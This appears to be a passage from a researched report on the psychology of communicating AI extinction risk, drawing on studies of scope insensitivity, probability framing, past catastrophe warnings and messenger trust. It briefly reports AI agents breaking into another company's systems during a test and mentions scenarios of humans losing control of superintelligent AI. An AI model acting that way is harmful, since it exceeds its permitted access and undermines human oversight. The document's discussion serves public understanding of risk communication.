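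Some researchers have tried to create a substitute for experience. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after something goes wrong, such as a cyberattack on satellites. In two experiments, participants who used it felt 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer to the risk than people who read a ready-made story on the same topic. Their views on policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. Making a risk feel close apparently does not guarantee that people will want much done about it. Neither experiment dealt with anything like extinction.

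### The number of victims

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People told that the measure would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Yudkowsky cited the result in a 2008 chapter on existential risk. He suggested that extinction triggers a different way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

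Critics of the bird study point out that its participants also learned that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population. They may have reasonably based their answers on proportions. People do something similar with human lives. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked in 1997 how many lives a $10 million medical grant would have to save to be worth funding. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, but 100,000 when it killed 290,000. If people respond to proportions, extinction should affect them more than most disasters, since it would kill 100% of the population.

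### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how much worse people consider human extinction than a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

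Someone who thinks mainly about the people killed will choose the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people, because it involves four times as many deaths as the difference between 80% and everyone. Parfit chose the second difference, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its members but loses its whole future if everyone dies. The researchers said that people who agreed with Parfit found extinction "uniquely bad", and varied the scenario to see what would change people's answers.

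| What participants considered | Uniquely bad, British sample | Uniquely bad, American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a long and ideal future | 77% | 67% |

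Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the lost future. The zebra and sterility scenarios support the point about deaths, because more people found extinction worse when there were fewer human victims to think about, although the sterility result in the American sample could be due to chance. The reminder is weaker evidence of neglect, because participants were told outright that extinction leaves humanity with no future, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The last scenario also included a world without war, crime or depression, which a reasonable person may not expect.

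The researchers gave the same task to people who had made preventing extinction their main cause. Even without a prompt, 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the usual order found extinction uniquely bad. Campaigners who feel that the loss of the future is what matters most about extinction are therefore unusual, and cannot assume that an audience will feel the same without explanation. They may not need the audience to feel this, because a warning that AI could kill everyone now alive appeals to the concern about immediate harm that most people already have.

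### What people think the chance is, and when they would act

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction this century from any cause. The median was 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese one, though the difference between the countries could be due to chance. In a separate survey, 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a median of 6%. The researchers collected the public's estimates between July 2022 and March 2024. These estimates may depend heavily on the question asked. In an earlier study, only about 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years.

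The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is, would normally set a far lower threshold for the death of eight billion people.

The priority people gave to preventing extinction also depended on whether they had to weigh it against other issues. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans in one sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

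In an experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Considering the city first lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. So people can take the number of victims into account when they have something to compare it with. Yet the two groups gave extinction almost the same priority over healthcare, education and other current problems.

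Teaching people to calculate expected value didn't work either. After 10 to 15 minutes of training with examples such as a volcanic eruption, participants had about the same threshold and priorities as an untrained group. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% instead of 12%.

Coleman and colleagues think that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Participants may also have believed that society could reduce the risk only slightly, or that helping people who are suffering now should come first. Someone who holds either view could accept a campaigner's probability and agree that extinction would be terrible without giving the risk a higher priority.

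### Exponential growth

To understand some warnings about AI, people have to imagine very rapid change. *AI 2027*, a widely discussed 2025 scenario, describes AI systems that speed up AI research until humans can no longer keep up. People are bad at projecting this kind of accelerating growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. At the same rate of growth it would be about 22,000, but most participants guessed less than a tenth of that.

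Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, can affect opinions about policy. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans underestimated how fast infections were growing, and that correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the same bias makes scenarios like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic and therefore easy to dismiss. This is plausible, but they infer it from the earlier experiments and do not test it. A reader may also reject the scenario for a different reason. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants only had to continue a curve, while a sceptic about AI can understand the curve and still doubt that it will continue. Some warnings also do not depend on such a curve. The argument that people could lose control of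 a system much smarter than themselves would hold even if the system took fifty years to build.

### Do reminders of death make people reject the message?

Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on the fear of death. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers psychological defences, so most people notice it and then dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it.

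Their argument relies on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people protect themselves from the terror of knowing they will die by believing in a culture that will outlast them and feeling that they live up to its values. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend those values more strongly. In an early test, 22 judges in Arizona set bail in a hypothetical prostitution case. Those who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, while the others set an average of $50.

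A 2010 review combined 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a substantial average effect. But journals are more likely to publish positive results than null ones, and many of the experiments were small. Many Labs 4 later repeated one of the classic studies in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. In the original study, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Many Labs 4 found no such effect, whether or not the laboratories had followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of terror management theory, which the original study had supported, objected that the organisers had departed from their plan by including laboratories with too few participants, and that the effect appeared in some analyses that excluded those laboratories. The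 organisers reanalysed the data under several rules and still found no convincing effect.

The failed replication leaves much less reason to base a communications strategy on the theory, though one failure doesn't refute it. The case for applying the theory to AI is also weak, because participants in these experiments usually write about their own death, and someone who reads about human extinction may not think of their own. If they do, the theory predicts that they will hold on to their existing values, which could include a dislike of technology companies or a wish to protect children. Some of the theory's supporters also think that conscious thoughts of death can lead people to take better care of their health. Direct tests of frightening messages are better evidence on whether audiences turn away, and they don't depend on the theory being right.

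### A single figure, a range or no number

Speakers who want to avoid a disputed number can say that extinction is "unlikely" or "a real possibility", but listeners will supply their own numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. David Budescu and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel. Readers took "very unlikely", which the panel uses for chances below 10%, to mean something considerably more probable. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words. Adam Harris and Adam Corner also found in 2011 that people read a higher probability into the same phrase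 when the event is more severe.

A single figure is clearer, but it implies more knowledge than anybody has. It also needs a time period. Spread evenly over a century, a 5% chance is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which sounds much smaller. In 1978 Slovic and colleagues told some people the risk of dying on a single car journey and others the risk over a lifetime of driving. Of those told the lifetime risk, 39% expected to wear seat belts more, compared with 10% of the others. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, most people find an annual risk of death around 1 in 1,000 unacceptable, and 1 in 2,000 is close to that level.

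When Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested ways of stating uncertainty in 2020, giving a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, though many speakers fear that a range will make them look ignorant. A vague verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust more. The tests used facts such as unemployment figures and included a live BBC News article. Uncertainty may also make people take a small risk more seriously. In the insurance experiment *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, fewer people refused to pay anything when the probability was ambiguous than when it was exact, and those who would pay were willing to pay more.

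The range of estimates for the chance of extinction from AI is hard to communicate because it comes mostly from disagreement among researchers. Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people prefer two vague sources to two precise sources that contradict each other, and consider conflicting sources less credible. A speaker who quotes the 2023 survey's range of 0 to 70% should therefore explain that it shows how far researchers differ, since listeners could easily mistake it for one expert's margin of error. Nobody seems to have compared the effect of this explanation with that of giving a single figure, or no number, for extinction from AI.

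The choice may also matter less than speakers expect. A campaigner who tells Americans that researchers put the risk from AI at 5% is giving them the same figure as the median American's estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes. The median American said that risk would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be the top priority.

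## What do earlier warnings of catastrophe teach?

Although nobody has faced a superintelligence, campaigners who warn about AI can learn from earlier public warnings about other disasters that had not yet happened, including nuclear war, asteroid strikes, mass computer failure and pandemics. In several of these cases, researchers measured what the warnings achieved.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched it, 62% of the television audience at that hour. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, who wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties and rallies. One of them boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue".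 Conservatives also expected the film to affect viewers strongly, and predicted hysteria. Doctors cleared their schedules for distraught viewers, but few people called the telephone hotlines.

Many researchers were ready to measure the large effect that everyone expected. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found no transformation in views of nuclear war or defence, but did find a small surprise, a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan. The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the research on the film and cited more than a dozen papers that looked for changes in policy views. The researchers had questioned groups ranging from national samples to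 single classrooms, from minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found an effect.

People did think about nuclear war more. They also became gloomier about food, shelter, medical care and their own chances of survival, so the film taught them something about what a war would be like. But the extra attention faded within several weeks. People who had not watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, so the publicity probably had more effect than the film itself.

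Fiske was not surprised that the film did not shift opinion on policy. About 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so there was little room for support to grow, and the film did not recommend a policy. Viewers also interpreted it through their existing opinions. Overpeck describes a news programme's interviews with two politically active families. The family that favoured a freeze called the film a slap in the face to complacent people, and the family that favoured a strong deterrent called it propaganda. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, also found that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, before the film aired.

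The evidence on political action is less consistent. Fiske reports no flood of calls or letters to the White House, while Overpeck writes that its switchboard operators needed a day to count the calls. Some viewers contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They found that people became more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activity, but less confident that their own actions would make any difference. Fiske's review had found no change in this confidence, which psychologists call efficacy. Fiske also found that antinuclear activists differed from other Americans mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and in believing they could help prevent it. If Schofield and Pavelchak are right, the film and its publicity strengthened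 one motive for activism but weakened people's belief that they could make a difference. But Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks three days after the broadcast, and the effects of the two events are hard to separate in a before-and-after survey.

Campaigners attribute more influence to the film than the studies found. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) credits it with a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want a mass movement on AI, list it among films that mobilised the public and raised the salience of an issue, meaning how high it ranks among the problems people think important. The studies do support a brief rise in attention, but they give little support to the claim about mobilisation. The freeze movement had already brought hundreds of thousands of people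 onto the streets of New York in June 1982, seventeen months before the film aired.

### One important viewer

A better argument for the film concerns its effect on Reagan. He watched a tape at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast and wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983 that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". People who quote this line often leave out his conclusion that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November 1983, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to "keep on doing what we're doing".

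In *The Day After*, David Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy. Reagan did take a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in January 1984. But that autumn also included a NATO exercise that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a first strike, and a briefing on American plans for nuclear war that Reagan described as "most sobering". Overpeck sees no immediate effect of the film on foreign policy, since Reagan still placed new missiles in Europe. Nobody can say how much the film contributed. Even if Craig is right, the film worked by affecting a president in private. That is closer to the quiet advocacy that AI campaigners have been moving away from than to a mass movement.

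### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan had told Americans about an even worse prospect, which he and four colleagues called nuclear winter. They had calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth by 15 to 25°C, causing crops to fail in countries far from the war. Their paper was due to appear in *Science* in December, but Sagan announced the result on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine that reached more than ten million homes. He also hired a public relations firm. An inset in *Parade* headed "Something you can do" suggested that readers write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell points out that this action was small compared with the danger.

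Sagan (1983) opened his *Foreign Affairs* article by observing that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence to be taken seriously. But publishing in a magazine first gave critics an easy target, and many scientists resented his use of his fame for advocacy, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public", a remark still repeated in a hostile blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). Later studies in the 1980s lowered the most extreme estimates of cooling but supported the general conclusion that a war between the superpowers would be a climatic disaster.

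Sagan damaged his own case for nuclear winter in 1991. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, he told a television audience that the smoke could have effects like those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which left Europe and North America without a summer, and that South Asia could face starvation. The monsoon still came. Zimmer (1992) explains in *Discover* magazine that most of the smoke rose only about two miles and mixed with water, which probably helped rain wash it out of the air. Richard Turco, one of Sagan's co-authors, complained that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist is left with one prediction. The fires did not refute nuclear winter, because they made less than 1% as much smoke as a full nuclear war would. But Sagan had used similar reasoning to make a forecast that people could check within months, and it was wrong. Someone whose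 warning of catastrophe can't be tested should expect the public to judge them by their smaller predictions.

Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that they mostly divide by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Each side suspects the other's motives. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the research and found large uncertainties at every step, from how many weapons the two sides would fire to how high the smoke would rise. With so much uncertainty, campaigners cannot offer anything like the climate scientists' message of 97% agreement.

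The public has largely forgotten about nuclear winter. For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), Paul Ingram surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States in January 2023. Only 5% of the British and 9% of the Americans claimed a good understanding of it from the debates of the 1980s, and even fewer claimed one from recent research. Half the participants then looked at two graphics about nuclear winter for a minute, and all participants read a fictional story in which Russia used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. About 18% of those who had seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike in return, compared with 21% of the others. The effect is small, and within either country alone it could be due to chance. Still, it is more than researchers found for *The Day After*, perhaps because the graphics showed people a new fact directly relevant to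 their decision. Ingram did not check whether the effect lasted.

### Asteroids and a number that changes

Astronomers can explain catastrophic risk to the public much more easily than people who warn about AI can. In the 1990s the planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised what became the Torino scale, named after the Italian city where astronomers adopted it in 1999. The scale rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 by combining the probability that it will hit the Earth with the energy it would release. A 0 means no hazard, while 8, 9 and 10 mean that a collision is certain and would cause local, regional or global destruction, respectively.

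The original wording frightened people more than the astronomers intended. Level 1 covered "events meriting careful monitoring" and levels 2 to 4 "events meriting concern", although nearly every asteroid on those levels drops to 0 after longer observation. In 2003 newspapers ran doomsday stories about a level 1 asteroid whose chance of impact was about one in a million. In 2005 Binzel and other astronomers changed the wording but kept the numbers and the calculations behind them. Level 1 became "normal" and levels 2 to 4 became "meriting attention by astronomers". They also added that new observations would most likely return the asteroid to level 0.

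The scale had its most public test in 2025. A telescope in Chile had detected asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and astronomers calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January the probability had passed 1%, which put the asteroid on level 3 and triggered an international notice under rules astronomers had agreed in advance. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week it had fallen to a few thousandths of 1%, and the asteroid returned to level 0.

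As measurements of an asteroid's path improve, the estimated chance of impact usually rises before it falls to zero, though this can look like incompetence. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that every point on it is equally likely. The Earth lies on that line and is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If further observations shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero, even though the asteroid's path has not changed.

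NASA and the European Space Agency published these changes as they happened and suffered no obvious loss of trust, although this judgement rests on the lack of a backlash rather than on surveys. They had several advantages. The two agencies used the same observations but calculated the probability independently, and their highest figures were close (the European one was 2.8%). Everyone knew that more observations would settle the question, so people who doubted the figure only had to wait. The asteroid was also a natural object, so no company stood to lose money if the public believed the warning, no government had to admit a mistake, and few people had a reason to attack the astronomers.

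AI campaigners can copy the practice of saying in advance what would raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The rest is harder to copy, for two reasons. When Hinton or Yudkowsky changes an estimate, other people don't have to change theirs, because they share no method of calculating the risk. The companies that campaigners warn about can also dispute the warnings.

### Disasters that did not come

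Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat the date as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing them. The failures that followed were mostly minor. For a few days, the Pentagon had trouble processing images from some spy satellites, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results because its computer had miscalculated their ages. Many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax.

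When people prepare for a catastrophe and it does not happen, they cannot tell from that alone whether they removed a danger or never faced one. The same would be true of a ban on superintelligence. The only way to find out is to look at what happened to people who did not prepare.

The economist John Quiggin compared how much different countries and organisations prepared for the year 2000 problem with how much disruption they suffered. Countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less than the United States or Britain, as had many schools and small businesses, but they did not suffer much more disruption. Quiggin concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary and that it would have been cheaper to repair many systems after they failed. Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters depended less on old computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed.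 The faults were real, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, but that did not mean every system needed expensive repairs before 2000.

The American influenza campaign of 1976 was a clearer false alarm. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a strain that resembled the one many experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Health officials feared another pandemic but were uncertain, and the warning lost that uncertainty as it moved up through the government. The head of the Centers for Disease Control wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread infection. The health secretary then wrote in a note that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire country, and about 45 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December. The vaccine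 had caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The virus had never spread beyond the army base, so the absence of a pandemic was not due to the vaccine.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding both to make the vaccine and to use it at once, without settling what evidence would make them change course. They did not blame officials for preparing. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. The distinction matters for AI too, because a government can prepare to stop a dangerous training run without committing itself to stop one.

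Even a real pandemic can look like a false alarm. The World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, but the new virus turned out to be milder than many had feared. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and European politicians accused the organisation of exaggerating the threat. Researchers later estimated that about 280,000 people had died in the first year.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

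In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody comes when one appears. In the early 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the idea by warning volunteers that they would receive an electric shock and then cancelling it. The volunteers showed less fear at the next warning. The experiment shows that fear can fade after a false alarm, but it doesn't show that people outside a laboratory ignore warnings.

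Researchers have mostly looked for the "cry wolf" effect in weather warnings, because forecasters give so many. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, after controlling for factors such as the strength of the storm. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2019 and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents did not know whether their county's rate was high or low. After two hurricanes threatened South Carolina in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter similarly found that an unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether people left the next time.

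The effect therefore seems to be real in some conditions but weaker than the fable suggests. How forecasters word a warning may matter more than how often they are wrong. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not help much. Telling participants the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

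A campaigner who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe can likewise remain credible if nothing happens, unlike one who says it will happen by a certain year. The former AI company employee told television viewers only that humanity might be gone in five years, but audiences can easily forget the "might". The one-sentence statement of 2023 gives no date, so it can never become a false alarm, though sceptics can fairly object that nobody can ever show it to be wrong.

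False alarms may weaken later warnings about AI more than weather research suggests. People in Alabama who hear a false tornado warning still have a reason to listen next time, because they have usually seen what a tornado did to some other town. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on the scale campaigners fear.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

| Warning | Physical evidence | Lived memory | Agreed measure | Clear response |
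|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, 1983 | Two destroyed cities and many weapons tests | The Second World War | Size of arsenals, but not the chance of war | A freeze or a stronger deterrent, depending on whom one asked |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Telescope observations | Almost none | Probability of impact and the Torino scale | Keep observing, and deflect it if necessary |
| Year 2000 problem | Programs that failed in tests | None | Share of systems repaired | Repair the programs |
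| Influenza, 1976 | One outbreak on an army base | Earlier pandemics | Number of cases, but not the chance of a pandemic | A vaccine |
| Extinction from AI | Bad behaviour by weaker systems | None | None | Disputed |

Trippenbach and colleagues think lived memory explains why *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, could succeed where warnings about AI have failed. In 1983 many people remembered bombed cities, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But the film did not change views on policy despite this advantage, and organisations repaired their computers without any memory of a similar disaster. Memory probably makes a danger easier to imagine but does little to settle what people should do about it.

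The physical evidence of danger from AI has improved. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which gave campaigners a real example. But this evidence is still less direct than it was for the Y2K bug, because people who see an AI system misbehave have to decide whether a far more capable one would do the same on a scale that nobody could reverse. Engineers could reproduce the exact Y2K fault harmlessly by changing a computer's clock.

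Experts could agree on levels of severity for AI and easily draw up a Torino scale. The scale would be almost impossible to use, though, because their estimates of probability are too far apart for them to agree where AI belongs on it. The lack of an agreed response may be a greater obstacle, given what Fiske found about efficacy. It is also the sharpest difference between AI and the year 2000 problem. Companies that ignored faulty dates risked their own payrolls and bank accounts, so they had a strong reason to pay for repairs. An AI company that slows down loses money and perhaps its lead, while everyone else shares any gain in safety.

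## Whom does the public believe about the danger?

Most people cannot examine AI companies' most advanced systems and will not work through the argument about superintelligence, so they have to decide whether to believe the person making it. In 2000 the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people about 25 hazards. Those who trusted the authorities in charge of a hazard thought it less risky, but mostly when they knew little about it. Few hazards are less familiar than superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, so trust probably matters a great deal here.

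### Competence, honesty and shared interest

Listeners mostly decide whether to trust a speaker by judging whether the speaker knows the subject, says what they really think, and cares about the same things as the listener. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman called these qualities ability, integrity and benevolence.

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss ran the classic experiment on source credibility in 1951. They gave students identical articles with different names attached. For example, they attributed an article about atomic submarines to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered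 the argument better than who had made it. Later studies found that the gap disappears only under certain conditions, so a distrusted campaigner should not rely on this effect.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. A speaker with reporting bias knows the truth but has a motive to say something else, while a speaker with knowledge bias is sincere but has a one-sided view because of their background. In their experiment, a politician who attacked a polluting company was more persuasive when listeners had expected him to side with business. Elaine Walster and colleagues found something similar in 1966. A convicted criminal who called for stronger courts persuaded readers at least as well as a prosecutor did, but he persuaded almost nobody when he called for weaker ones.

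People put more trust in speakers who seem to argue against their own interest. Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum (1997) found the same pattern in surveys about environmental hazards. Companies gained the most trust by showing concern, which people did not expect of them, while citizens' groups gained the most by showing expertise.

### Six kinds of messenger

| Messenger | What they know | Why a listener might doubt them |
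|---|---|---|
| Company heads | Their unreleased systems and their plans | They gain from investment and from rules that suit them |
| Company researchers | How the newest systems behave | They have salaries and often shares |
| Academics | The science, though often not the newest systems | Some take money from AI companies |
| Campaigners | The argument and the policies | Their organisations depend on public concern |
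| Former employees | What they saw before they left | They may have shares or a grievance |
| Clergy and doctors | Little about AI | They may seem to be speaking outside their field |

Pollsters usually ask whether people trust these groups in general, or trust them to handle AI well, but rarely whether people believe what the groups say about extinction. Trust in companies is low. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 55% among AI experts overall, 60% among those at universities and 39% among those at private companies. Gallup and Bentley University found in the same year that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023.

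The public trusts academics more. In 2024, 76% of Americans told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. But Fiske and Cydney Dupree found in 2014 that Americans saw scientists as competent but not warm, much as they saw lawyers and chief executives. Hinton has an advantage over most academics because he helped invent the technology and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers.

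The public relations firm Edelman found in 2025 that 58% of people across 28 countries trusted non-governmental organisations to do what is right, which is the closest figure for trust in campaigners. Business scored 62%, so the distrust of AI companies does not come from a dislike of companies in general. Pollsters seldom ask about a company's researchers and executives separately, and seldom ask about former employees.

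The public trusts doctors much more than clergy, a difference that campaigners looking for "trusted messengers" tend to underestimate. In Gallup's 2024 survey of professions, 76% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses highly, compared with 53% for doctors, 30% for clergy and below 20% for business executives. Doctors also had relevant expertise on nuclear war that they lack on superintelligence. They could explain why hospitals would be unable to treat the burned, and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War won the Nobel Peace Prize for this in 1985.

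A religious leader can speak about what people owe each other without claiming technical knowledge, and Pope Leo XIV has said that he chose his name partly because of AI. But a trusted figure can lose trust by taking up a disputed subject. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after Pope Francis published a letter on climate change in 2015, and found no general rise in concern. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the letter tended to consider the Pope less credible on the climate.

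### Warnings as advertising

The people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He adds that the fantasy of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing.

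This criticism is strongest without an accusation of lying. A company head may be sincerely afraid and still benefit from saying so. Investors hear that the technology is immensely powerful, and politicians may respond with rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The warning carries little risk for the company, since it concerns a future system and nobody can test it. Meanwhile the company keeps building the technology, and an ordinary person might reasonably think that someone who believed the warning would stop. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion by the end of its first day of trading.

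People inside AI companies say that if they stopped, someone less careful would take the lead. This position is coherent, but it also lets them keep their jobs, so an outsider cannot use it to tell who is sincere. The risk warnings in a company's prospectus are not much help either, because American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and doing so also protects them from later lawsuits.

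There are better replies to the charge that AI companies warn of danger to market their products. Yudkowsky was warning about AI well before these companies existed, when there was no product to advertise. Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings and do not run AI companies. Businesses with dangerous products have also usually played down the danger, as cigarette makers did for decades. The warnings would be an odd marketing strategy, because telling customers that a product might kill everyone invites lawsuits, protests and regulation.

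Some journalists find the insiders convincing in person. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, mention the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and win favourable rules. They reply that the dozens of company insiders they have talked to for months sound increasingly frightened. This is evidence that the fear is real, but weaker evidence that it is justified, and VandeHei and Allen concede that the warnings are impossible to validate.

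The marketing criticism is a good reason to discount a company head's statements about the danger, as one would an oil executive's views on oil, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Listeners can instead look for people who say the same thing and have nothing to sell. In September 2026, a researcher tried to become one of those people.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

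Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected people to call this advertising, and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express more fear in private. If so, the companies understate the danger in public, whereas the marketing criticism predicts that they would exaggerate it.

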